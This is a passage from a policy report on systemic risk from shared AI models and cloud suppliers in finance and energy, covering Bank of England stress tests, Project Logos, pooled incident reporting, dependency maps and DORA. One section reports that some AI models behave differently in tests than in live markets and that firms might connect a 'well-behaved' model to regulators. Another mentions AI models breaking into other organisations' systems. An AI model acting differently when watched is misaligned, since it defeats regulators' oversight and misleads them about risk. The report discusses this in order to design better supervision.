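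Requiring firms to use more suppliers would not easily solve the problem. Participants in the Canadian workshop objected that there are few suppliers to choose from and that leaving one is difficult. When asked to choose up to two measures, 52 per cent picked legislation covering AI providers and 27 per cent picked moving models to alternative suppliers. An expert panel at the Bank of England expects AI use to grow faster than firms' ability to replace a provider, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*.

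### One flaw in many firms

A shared component can give attackers a way into many firms, as well as causing accidental outages. An attacker who wants to break into fifty banks normally has to find a weakness in each one, but if all fifty run the same flawed software, finding that flaw may be enough. Even excellent security teams at the banks may not know about the flaw, because the vendor doesn't know about it either.

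AI mainly changes how fast this can happen. The European Systemic Risk Board has warned that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours, The Brussels Times reports. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and the Bank of England considers it unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Bank expects that firms will have to update their software more often, and any update can go wrong.

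If a vendor sends a security update to five firms and waits a day before sending it to the other 95, a faulty update disrupts five firms instead of 100. But attackers may also learn from the update where to find the flaw it fixes, and 95 firms remain exposed for another day. That delay adds little risk if attackers need weeks to exploit the flaw, but it could be disastrous if they need only hours. Faster attacks therefore push firms towards updating simultaneously, which is how the faulty CrowdStrike file did so much damage.

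In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The letter followed incidents in which new AI models had broken into other organisations' systems over the internet, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Bailey asked financial institutions to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", and pointed out that shared providers could spread such disruption across borders.

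Recovery plans often assume that the rest of the sector is healthy. A bank in trouble expects its supplier's engineers and specialist contractors to be available, and other banks to keep making payments. If many firms are disrupted at once, they all need the same engineers. That is a good reason for Bailey to ask that firms be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. This ability would help with a damaged system, but much less with a model that runs only on its provider's computers.

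Breeden has also described the possibility of one bank taking over another's basic functions during a disruption. This could work well after a failure confined to one firm, like Knight Capital's. After a failure in a shared cloud, the bank stepping in would need to be one that doesn't use that cloud. The same problem would arise if a provider switched off a shared service as a precaution, which UK Finance, the industry's trade body, notes could also disrupt many firms.

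### What firms don't record

Surveys depend on what the person filling them in knows. A bank's head of technology can list the systems the bank has approved, but employees also use unapproved chatbots. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and more than half of the employees who used AI said they had hidden their use of it. The survey covered all kinds of work, so the proportion in finance could be quite different. Still, if analysts at thirty funds privately ask the same chatbot about the same news, every fund could report that it uses no AI in trading.

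Ordinary software can also contain AI that the buyer does not count. One firm may report an accounting package with a built-in assistant as an AI system, while a competitor leaves the same package out. These differences matter more when adding firms together than when tracking one firm over time, and a regulator needs the total to judge a sector-wide risk.

Even a complete and accurate list would describe only normal conditions. In the British survey, 40 per cent of respondents rated critical dependencies on third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected to do so within one to three years. Those answers measure concern but don't show how the firms' systems would behave if a provider failed, which would depend on what all its other customers did.

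Suppose three model providers handle 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a sector's requests, and each has a quarter more capacity than it normally needs. If the largest fails and all its customers switch to the other two, demand there doubles. Their spare capacity equals only 12.5 per cent of the sector's requests, so they can serve only a quarter of the displaced requests unless their existing customers lose service. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble on the same morning. Some observers suspected that ChatGPT's users had overwhelmed the other two, but this was not confirmed.

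## Testing many firms at once

When a large AI provider fails, the damage depends partly on whether its customers' fallback plans all rely on the same competitor. Each customer knows only its own plan, but a regulator can collect the plans beforehand and combine them. In a system-wide exercise, a regulator gives many firms the same scenario and examines their combined answers. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England ran the first such exercise to span banks, funds and insurers. It studied a market crash, not AI, but the method could work for AI too.

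### Three funds and one bank

Suppose three funds need £30 million, £40 million and £50 million after a market shock, and each plans to borrow the money from the same bank. In such a shock the bank would lend up to £60 million in total, so each plan works in the fund's own stress test, even though the three funds together need £120 million. A fund that phoned the bank to check would not discover the shortfall, because the bank could truthfully offer any one fund the full amount it needs.

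A regulator that collects all three plans sees requests totalling £120 million. It tells the funds to expect only half of what they requested and asks them to answer again. All three now plan to raise the remaining £60 million by selling bonds to the same bank, which would buy up to £40 million in total.

| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C | Total | Bank's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers: borrow | £30m | £40m | £50m | £120m | £60m |
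| Second answers: sell bonds | £15m | £20m | £25m | £60m | £40m |

Again the plans exceed the bank's limit only when added together. The funds are still £20 million short, and they would have to cut their prices until someone else bought the bonds. The regulator could not have found this second shortage in the first set of answers, because nobody was planning to sell anything then.

If each fund had held a sixth of its need in cash, the three would have had just enough. But holding cash costs money, and each fund's own test shows that it doesn't need to.

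### How the Bank ran its exercise

The Bank of England (2024) published the results of its system-wide exploratory scenario in November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. They accounted for more than 60 per cent of trading in gilts in 2023. The participating banks did about 74 per cent of banks' gilt repo business, in which an investor borrows cash for a short time and hands over bonds as security.

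The scenario lasts ten business days. Geopolitical tensions suddenly worsen, and bond prices drop around the world. The yield on gilts rises by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the crisis of autumn 2022. The extra yield on company bonds rises by 1.3 points, about as much as at the start of the pandemic. A mid-sized hedge fund then defaults, so lenders start to worry about their other clients.

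Firms started from their real balance sheets on 31 October 2023, and the exercise went through four steps:

1. Funds, insurers and pension schemes calculated their losses and described what they would do each day, and why. Banks said which clients they would lend to and what they would buy. Every firm estimated the margin it would pay or receive, which is the security that traders hand over to cover losses or greater risk.
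2. The Bank queried odd answers, added the rest together and scaled them up to allow for firms that had not taken part. It also compared what each side of a deal expected of the other.
3. The Bank and two other regulators met the firms. They warned them about heavy selling of company bonds, and told some that they were counting on loans the banks might refuse.
4. The Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the first answers. Company bonds fell further, and borrowing and hedging became harder. Firms then reconsidered their plans.

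An ordinary stress test stops after the first step. Central banks also have computer models of the whole system, but these rely on assumptions about how firms would behave, which is what the Bank asked about.

### What the answers added up to

The shock led to margin calls of about £94 billion on funds, insurers and pension schemes. They could meet most of these calls by pledging bonds and other assets, but problems arose when they tried to rebuild their reserves.

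Much of the pressure came from liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which help pension schemes match their future payments and often use borrowed money. These funds asked the schemes for £16.5 billion of new capital within days. Many schemes had already agreed which assets to sell in that case, and their lists looked similar, often with company bonds near the top.

Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of sterling company bonds, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. After the first round, about £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer. When the Bank lowered prices for the second round, some insurers and pension schemes began buying, but about £2 billion remained unsold. Most sellers needed the cash whatever the price, while many potential buyers needed weeks or months to arrange money and study the companies.

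The gilt market held up, but narrowly. Investors sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with about £38 billion sold by LDI and pension funds in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. LDI funds had built up larger reserves since then, partly because regulators required them to. Even so, the sales used up 70 per cent of what banks would buy before demanding better terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

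The Bank looked for a selling loop in company bonds, like the one among the ten funds with a shared risk limit, but did not find one. Firms' combined selling made the fall in company bond prices worse, and sellers then had to sell more bonds to raise the same cash. But the lower prices created little new need for cash, so the fall did not feed on itself.

### Where firms misjudged each other

More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to meet at least some urgent needs. According to the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have lent more to. The banks had the money to lend, but each sensibly held back because it was worried about which client might default next.

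In this scenario, few funds badly needed the extra loans, so the refusals did little harm. In a worse scenario, a fund that had counted on a loan might have sold bonds into a falling market instead.

Firms also misjudged clearing houses, though this time they erred on the side of caution. The typical member of a clearing house expected initial margin, the security that covers possible future losses, to rise nine times as much as the clearing house itself expected. Members had assumed a jump like those in earlier crises. But the clearing houses' models already included data from 2020 and 2022, so the clearing houses were requiring more margin before the scenario began. After several calm years, the same assumption could lead members to expect too small a rise.

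The two sides' estimates agreed where a simple public formula determined a payment. Estimates of how AI traders would react seem less likely to agree, because those reactions follow no formula that another firm could look up. Even the managers of the firm using the AI may not know how it would react. A pension scheme can read out its list of assets to sell, but a fund that uses an AI agent would have to run the agent on the scenario to find out what it would do.

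The results can also go out of date, and the market that passed in the exercise might have failed a year later. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023, but by November 2024 they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by a tenth during a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, which would more than double the total and exhaust what banks were willing to buy.

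### When systems fail instead of prices

All the firms in that exercise had working computers. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* covers the opposite case, in which prices are normal at first but firms can't make payments or settle trades. Large firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, and institutions that the Bank doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers.

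The Bank ran two earlier versions, called cyber stress tests. The 2022 test dealt with corrupted data in a retail payment system. FIN, a trade news service, reports that in 2024 the Bank asked firms to model a suspected attack on the settlement of trades, then a confirmed attack and a longer one. Firms planned well for themselves but understood less well how their decisions could destabilise everyone else.

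For example, a bank that suspects an attack on a settlement system may disconnect to protect itself. If one bank does this, the system keeps running for the others, but if most banks act on the same suspicion, payments stop even if there was no attack. Data centres in Virginia similarly disconnected from a grid that was still supplying power. One of the main findings of the 2024 test was that firms need to understand what disconnecting involves, so that they can keep the connections that are safe enough. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that large payments between institutions may have no substitute route.

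The tests also measure success for the whole system. The Financial Policy Committee wants the financial system to be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due. But the Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* supports the Committee's view that rushing to meet that deadline can do more harm than missing it. A bank that restarts with corrupted data could send the errors to every other bank.

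The current test, launched in April 2026, involves the disruption of a cloud provider and other suppliers. None of the other exercises has come as close to testing the shared dependencies that surveys reveal. The Bank has aligned it with SIMEX26, the latest in a series of live rehearsals. In the previous rehearsal, the sector practised a complete shutdown and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. A rehearsal shows whether people can coordinate on the day, while in the stress test they work out the consequences in more detail.

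This should help with outages that hit many firms at once. Breeden said in June that authorities should now consider such outages more likely. But the Bank will not publish its findings until summer 2027. It is also unclear how much the scenario will reveal about AI, since a firm can lose its cloud service without anyone examining which models ran there or what replaced them.

### Project Logos

Central banks are also building their own market to watch how AI traders behave in it. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes this joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's innovation centres in London and the euro area are working on it.

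The researchers will give simulated asset managers money to invest under controlled conditions. Some managers follow fixed rules, and others are language models. The researchers plan to compare how the models interpret information, divide their capital and respond to constraints over time, and to find out which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike.

Comparing language models with fixed rules is valuable because Ross and colleagues compared their models only with random traders. If rule-based managers in Logos herd just as much as language models, AI may not be the main problem. If the models herd only when they share a prompt or a news source, a regulator would know to ask firms about their prompts and news sources.

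The project had published no results by late August 2026, when BIS still listed it as ongoing. Even good results would be about managers that central banks designed. The results could show which features of an AI trader cause herding, but someone would still have to find out how many AI traders in real markets have those features.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), British MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. They recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. They also recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring their services to the financial sector under regulators' oversight.

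All three rejected the description, as reported in FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Bank's answer came from Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenarios are valuable for AI, and listed work already under way:

- scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, which will feed into the Bank's wider stress testing
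- simulations of when AI traders herd
- AI scenarios for tests of cyber and operational resilience

The letter also said that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though this could change rapidly.

The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting, but the Committee had asked for a particular test, and the letter does not commit the Bank to testing the AI models that firms use against a market scenario. The second system-wide exercise, which the Bank launched in December 2025, is about private markets, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*.

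There is a reasonable case for this order of work. In the October survey, only 2 per cent of British respondents' AI agents had broad autonomy, so a full exercise on AI trading might have had little to test. But the first exercise took 17 months, from June 2023 to November 2024. If the Bank starts only when AI trading is common, the results could arrive more than a year too late. A trial with a few willing firms would avoid most of that delay at a modest cost.

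Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, seemed partly satisfied with the Bank and much less so with the Treasury. Andy Bruce of Reuters quotes her as saying that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", while the powers over critical suppliers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister told the Committee that the government expected to make its first decisions on designation in 2026.

### Asking the AI systems directly

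A more ambitious proposal, from Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, is to connect a regulator's AI system to those of the firms it supervises. The regulator's system would send a hypothetical event, such as a fall in prices, and each firm's system would reply with what it would do, without involving the firm's staff. The regulator would add up the replies, work out their effect and ask again. Danielsson and Uthemann report no trial of the idea.

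The main advantage of testing many firms at once is that it can show successive rounds of selling. Suppose five firms each have an AI system that sells £100 million of shares once the price has fallen by a set percentage. The firms' thresholds are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 per cent, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point.

| Initial fall | Firms that end up selling | Final fall |
|---|---|---|
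| 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 3% | 4 | 7% |
| 4% | 4 | 8% |
| 6% | 5 | 11% |

An initial fall of up to 2 per cent triggers no sales, but a fall of 3 per cent triggers the first sale, which triggers the second, and so on. An exercise with two rounds would find only the first two sellers and predict a fall of 5 per cent. The regulator needs five rounds to find that the selling stops at 7 per cent, and it has to repeat them for several initial falls to find the tipping point. Connected computers could easily run that many rounds, which would exhaust people in meetings.

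A regulator could also test remedies by asking the same systems how they would respond to a promise of emergency lending, to see whether the first firm would still sell. Danielsson and Uthemann consider this important because AI could shorten a crisis from days to minutes. They also suggest that central banks prepare lending that starts automatically, since officials may not have time to meet.

### Whether the answers would be reliable

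Firms might give the answers that a regulator wants to see. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that firms' systems produce the information regulators demand while also optimising against those demands. The risk depends on how the regulator uses the answers. The Bank told participants in its exercise that it was not testing their individual resilience, so they had little to gain by looking good. Danielsson and Uthemann want to use the same links to check whether firms comply with rules, which would give firms a strong reason to connect a well-behaved version of their model. A regulator should probably keep sector-wide testing separate from compliance checks.

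An AI model might also behave differently in a test without anyone at the firm intending it. Breeden noted in June that some models do this. A test scenario could be easy to recognise, for example because it describes a crash that isn't in the news. One safeguard would be to compare the answers with what the same systems did on volatile days. This wouldn't show how they would act in a severe crash, but it could expose a model that takes more risk in the market than in tests.

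The answers also go out of date. Hedge funds reversed their position in gilt repo within about a year, and a firm can replace an AI model overnight. The automated links would have an advantage over meetings here, because a regulator could repeat the questions after every major update. The regulator would have to question the system as deployed, with its current holdings, and ask each question several times because language models' answers vary.

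Secrecy is a harder problem. Danielsson and Uthemann say that firms wouldn't have to share their data, but the replies would still reveal a strategy. In the example of five firms, seven well-chosen questions can locate a selling threshold anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent to within a tenth of a point. Someone who broke into the link could learn how far to push a price to set off the selling. The Bank's exercise also collected sensitive plans, and the Bank removed the scales from one chart to protect the firms behind it. But those plans described one scenario on one date, whereas an intruder could keep asking new questions through a permanent link. Limiting the number of questions would help, but it would also mean finding fewer tipping points.

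Finally, the next crisis may not resemble any scenario. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that crises tend to start where supervisors aren't looking, which is a good reason not to treat a reassuring result from any stress test as proof of safety. Exercises can still turn up unexpected things. The Bank had not chosen to study the market for bonds backed by mortgages and car loans, but it learned from firms' answers that pension schemes planned to raise about £5 billion from funds that hold these bonds. The refusal of loans and the similar lists of assets to sell would also matter in many other crises.

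The objection about tailored answers seems the most damaging, because such answers could make a dangerous sector look safe. Outdated answers and missing scenarios leave gaps that further tests can narrow.

### What an exercise for a grid could look like

A grid operator could adapt the Bank's method to data centres, batteries and car chargers. Suppose a region has 60 data centres that each use 50 MW. The operator sends every owner the same scenario, in which a damaged line causes three voltage dips within a minute, and asks when each site would disconnect from the grid and when it would reconnect. It then calculates how those responses would change the voltage and asks the remaining sites again.

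| Round | Voltage the owners are told about | Sites that leave | Demand lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three dips in a minute | 30 | 1,500 MW |
| 2 | 7% above normal | 12 | 2,100 MW |
| 3 | 9% above normal | 4 | 2,300 MW |
| 4 | 10% above normal | 0 | 2,300 MW |

The first loss of demand and the rise in voltage to 7 per cent above normal are modelled on events in July 2024, and the second wave of disconnections on events in July 2026. The other figures are invented. The operator should also add up the answers about reconnecting. If all 46 sites reconnect on the same five-minute timer, 2,300 MW of demand returns at once, just after the operator has turned down the power stations.

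A real exercise would have to send each site its own voltage, since a dip is deepest near the fault, but in a market everyone sees much the same price.

Planners can calculate how fixed settings will respond, so an exercise would be most useful where people or machine-learning software decide how to respond. Staff may choose when to reconnect a site, and a battery controller may balance the price against the battery's remaining charge. The firm would run a copy of the controller on the scenario and report how much power it would draw or supply. The operator would then update the price or frequency and send the new value to the firm.

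Owners could give misleading answers here too, especially if an honest answer would require them to buy new equipment. But a grid operator can check the answers sooner than a financial regulator can, because small voltage dips are common and a fault recorder shows whether a site stayed connected as its owner said it would. If a site disconnects in small dips despite its owner's answers, the operator has good reason to assume it will disconnect in a large one.

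## Finding patterns in reports from many firms

A system-wide exercise shows how firms expect to act in an imagined shock. Reports from many firms on how their AI systems have performed can reveal problems that develop slowly, including errors too rare in any one firm for its staff to notice. If the reports name suppliers, a regulator can work out which suppliers' failures would affect many firms at once.

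### Four errors at each of twenty firms

Suppose twenty electricity suppliers use AI to prepare bills, and about 1 per cent of customers get a wrong bill each year. A flaw doubles the rate to 2 per cent for customers who have just moved home. Each supplier has 200 such customers, so it expects two wrong bills among them and finds four.

Chance often produces a gap of that size. If each of n customers independently has a probability p of getting a wrong bill, the average number of errors is np. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). For one supplier this is √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1.4 errors, so four errors are 1.4 standard deviations above the expected two. A supplier with no flaw would find four or more errors in about one year in seven.

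| Suppliers pooled | Customers | Errors expected | Errors found | Standard deviation | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 40 | 80 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

The number of extra errors grows in proportion to the number of suppliers, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A single supplier would need twenty years of data to match the last row, and it would have replaced the model long before then. The consultancy Frontier Economics describes this kind of harm, without the numbers, in its *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026).

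The calculation assumes that one customer's error makes another's no more likely. But suppose the normal error rate for people who move home varies by about 0.3 percentage points from year to year at every supplier, perhaps because some years bring complicated new tariffs. Across 4,000 customers, that adds a variation of 12 errors, which does not average out. The standard deviation rises to √(6.3² + 12²) ≈ 13.6, so 80 errors are only about three standard deviations above normal.

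Comparing suppliers with each other avoids much of this problem. Suppose half of the suppliers use model A, and they account for 60 of the 80 errors. Complicated tariffs would affect both halves alike, producing about 40 errors in each. If the model made no difference, the number of errors in one half would have a standard deviation of √(80 × ½ × ½) ≈ 4.5, so 60 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 40. Suppliers that chose model A might also have more difficult customers, but the regulator would still have a good reason to examine the model. It could make this comparison only if it knew which suppliers used model A.

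### What each firm would report

The next table shows a possible record for one electricity supplier's forecasting system.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps a regulator find |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 4.2, installed 3 March | Errors that begin at many firms after the same update |
| Scale | Forecasts 3,000 MW of peak demand | How large a shared error could be |
| Supplier | The vendor of the forecasting tool | Firms that would suffer if the vendor failed |
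| Underlying suppliers | The developer of the base model and the cloud region that runs it | Dependencies hidden behind different vendors |
| Data sources | Weather forecasts from provider W | Different models that bad data would mislead together |
| Authority to act | Recommends purchases, which a trader approves | How quickly an error could do harm |
| Fallback | Switch to model B | Firms that would all turn to the same substitute |
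| Incidents | 12 January: forecast 9% too low | Failures with a common cause |
| Near misses | 4 February: staff rejected a forecast that was 30% too low | Flaws that have not yet done any harm |

A near miss is a failure that a person or a safeguard stopped in time. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes.

Firms would have to use the same names and definitions in their reports. If one firm enters a vendor's brand name and another enters the vendor's parent company, a computer will count two vendors. If one firm counts only the wrong bills that customers complain about while another checks a random sample of bills, their error rates aren't comparable.

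Many firms could not yet complete the form. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors held a roundtable with auditors and audit committee members from energy companies. Its *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input* reports that some companies already keep registers of their AI, but others are still trying to find out where they use it. AI inside suppliers' tools was a particular difficulty. The institute wants Ofgem to give internal auditors a bigger role, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but surveys of financial firms suggest a similar problem.

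Asking each vendor once for its underlying suppliers would take less work and be more accurate than asking all of its customers. If the vendor later switched to another base model, it could correct one record instead of one for each customer. Firms should also be able to answer "unknown", because it would be important for a regulator to learn that, say, half the sector can't name the model behind its forecasts.

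### From records to a dependency map

A dependency map records which models, data sources and suppliers firms rely on, and what they use them for. The table shows part of such a map for six electricity suppliers that use AI to forecast a combined peak demand of 10,000 MW.

| Supplier | Peak demand | Model | Weather data | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 MW | A | W | Model B |
| 2 | 2,000 MW | A | W | Model B |
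| 3 | 2,000 MW | A | X | Last week's demand |
| 4 | 1,500 MW | B | W | Model A |
| 5 | 1,000 MW | B | W | Last week's demand |
| 6 | 500 MW | C | W | Model B |

A regulator could analyse it like this:

1. Add up the demand behind each component. Model A forecasts 7,000 MW, and weather provider W supplies data for 8,000 MW.
2. Remove one component. Without model A, suppliers 1, 2 and 3 lose their forecasts.
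3. Follow the fallbacks. Suppliers 1 and 2 switch to model B, which now has to forecast 7,500 MW instead of 2,500 MW.
4. Check what the switch does to everyone else. If model B fails under the extra work, suppliers 4 and 5 lose their forecasts as well. Supplier 4 had planned to fall back on model A, which is already down.

Weather data is the biggest shared dependency here, but a register limited to AI models would omit it. If W's forecast were wrong, switching from model A to model B would not help, because suppliers of both models use that forecast.

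The map can't show how similar the systems' decisions are, because models with no common supplier often make the same mistakes. A regulator therefore also needs the pooled error counts.

An attacker could use such a map to learn that one weather provider influences 80 per cent of demand. The map would also contain commercial secrets. A regulator can reduce the danger by storing firms' names separately from their records, keeping the combined map off the internet and publishing only totals. Firms may still worry about what the law allows others to request. In its consultation on AI assurance, Ofgem promised to respect requests for confidentiality, subject to duties such as those under the Freedom of Information Act.

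Counting errors requires much less disclosure than drawing a map, because the regulator needs only the total. Suppose firms A, B and C have 4, 3 and 5 errors. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, which one firm adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Firm | Errors | Shared with A and B | Shared with B and C | Shared with A and C | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
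| A | 4 | +57 | | +90 | 151 |
| B | 3 | −57 | +21 | | −33 |
| C | 5 | | −21 | −90 | −106 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The regulator learns that there were 12 errors but not which firms made them, so it cannot check whether any one firm's count is plausible. It could still compare users of different models by totaling each group's errors separately.

### When a pattern should prompt an inquiry

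A threshold that accounts for the damage a component could cause is better than one based on market share alone, because most of a sector may use the same harmless tool. Suppose a bad forecast from a shared component could be 10 per cent too low, and the grid operator keeps 600 MW of spare generation to cover forecasting errors. If a component is used to forecast more than 6,000 MW of demand, its error could exceed that reserve. Model A and weather provider W are over this limit. Model B is well under it on a normal day, but goes over it when suppliers 1 and 2 switch to it as a backup.

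When the regulator monitors pooled errors, it has to trade off false alarms against missed problems. Suppose it monitors 500 groups of customers, each with 40 expected errors a year, and nothing is wrong in any of them. An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal would go off for about 14 groups a year. At three standard deviations, it would go off for one or two. The stricter alarm would catch a doubling of the error rate 99 per cent of the time, but it would miss a rise in the rate from 1 to 1.25 per cent nearly nine times out of ten.

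The timing of reports can also be a warning. If twenty firms each have a certain kind of near miss about once a year, at unrelated times, three or more will report one in the same week about once every 2.7 years, and four or more about once every 29 years. A regulator that opens an inquiry whenever four or more firms report in the same week would therefore rarely waste time on coincidences, although it should first check for an obvious shared cause such as a storm.

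The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A threshold that automatically restricted a model could disrupt the whole sector for no reason. If it only led the regulator to ask the vendor and a few customers for more data, a false alarm every year or two would be worth accepting to catch a flaw in thousands of bills.

### Europe's first year of pooled incidents

The EU already pools incident reports from its financial sector, though they are not specifically about AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to report major technology incidents since January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets, analysed the first year's reports in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026).

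Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, and about a third affected more than one country. Failures at outside organisations, including technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure operators, caused 29 per cent of the incidents. Most incidents did little damage, and almost 60 per cent affected fewer than 1,000 customers or none.

Two of the largest events had causes outside the firms that reported them. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped the euro area's main system for large payments for about ten hours. On 28 April, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. Large banks' data centres kept running on generators, but customers couldn't reach them because internet connections failed, and shops' card terminals ran out of battery or went offline. A bank that had tested only its own generators would have passed its test and still lost much of its business that day.

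The published analysis does not show how many incidents involved AI. Its cause categories include system failures, human error and malicious actions, and a bad decision by an AI model could fall under several. A regulator that wants to find AI failures would need to add a question about them.

The number of reports can also exceed the number of failures, because many small banks share one provider and a single fault there can produce dozens of reports. The 29 per cent comes to about 980 incidents. If each failure had produced thirty reports, there would have been only about 33 failures. A regulator needs both figures to know how often suppliers fail and how widely the damage spreads.

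Under-reporting could hide the patterns that pooling reports should reveal. If the twenty electricity suppliers reported only half of their wrong bills, the regulator would receive 40 reports instead of 80, and 40 is the number it expects when nothing is wrong. Uneven reporting can also mislead. European banks reported 0.57 incidents per firm and payment companies 0.23, but the supervisors warn against treating such differences as a measure of risk. In one small sector, one firm had raised the total by applying the criteria differently for much of the year.

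The first year's data had other problems. About 15 per cent of the incidents that firms notified had no final report by the cut-off date, so the analysis left them out. Almost 40 per cent of reports listed a cost of zero. The supervisors suspect that some of these zeros are mistakes, since firms should have counted staff time. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. The supervisors planned to introduce automatic checks in 2026, which should catch errors like that but won't find incidents that firms never reported.

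DORA's incident reports are better suited to learning from failures than to containing them. A firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within another 72 hours, and the final one up to a month later. The worldwide ChatGPT outage in July 2026 lasted two to three hours, so it ended before even the first notification would have been due.

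For slow, small harms, the more fundamental limit is that firms report only "major" incidents, and each firm judges an incident by its effect on that firm. Four wrong bills at one firm would never qualify, even if nineteen other firms had the same four. Pooled incident reports can therefore reveal shared outages, but a regulator needs routine error counts to find shared mistakes.

### Registers of suppliers in the EU

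DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the European supervisors use the registers to find dependencies that go beyond a single firm. They consider how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, how hard the supplier would be to replace and which functions it supports.

In November 2025, this process produced a list of 19 critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) confirms that the supervisors started with the data in the registers, so no firm could have produced the list from its own records. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes companies that provide cloud computing, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology.

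For each critical provider, a lead supervisor can examine how it manages risk and make recommendations. The European Central Bank then tells the relevant banks about the risks. It has also announced a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers as part of its 2027 to 2029 priorities.

The scheme has a fairly small staff of about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each provider, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. For example, a European supervisor may be able to inspect a subsidiary in Dublin when the engineers who decide how the service works are in Seattle.

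A register of contracts can show that forty banks buy from one cloud company, but not which models they run there, which version they use or whether the models may act on their own. In July 2026, the supervisors set out how they expect financial firms to manage technology risks from the most advanced AI models. The statement put no new duties on AI developers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* points out, so any extra information about the models has to come through their customers' contracts.

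New EU banking guidelines will extend similar records to suppliers outside technology. But they exclude market information services, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026). DORA may already cover a digital data feed as a technology service. If it doesn't, a source that feeds bad data to many trading models at once could be missing from both registers.

The supervisors plan to link the incident reports to the registers. This would let them trace a cluster of failures to the contracts the affected firms have in common, and then find other firms that have the same supplier but have not yet had a problem.

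### Critical suppliers in Britain

The UK Treasury has designated units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to the financial system. These first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA now oversee the suppliers jointly (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

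The four companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. They must also follow rules on governance and their own supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The supply chain rules could help regulators identify suppliers beyond the first in the chain, which banks' own records often don't show.

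The Treasury Committee had wanted the list to include the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies. It includes Google and Microsoft, which supply AI as well as computing, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The oversight also covers only the resilience of services, so a model that stayed online all year could meet every requirement even if it gave two hundred lenders the same bad advice.

The regime doesn't cover energy firms, even if they use the same cloud providers as financial firms. A fault at one of the four companies might disrupt electricity suppliers and banks at the same time, but only the financial regulators would have a formal right to ask the company about it. The British regulators have an agreement with their EU counterparts to share information about critical suppliers. A similar agreement with Ofgem would be an easy way to close part of this gap, particularly if both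 sectors recorded suppliers under the same identifiers.

### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

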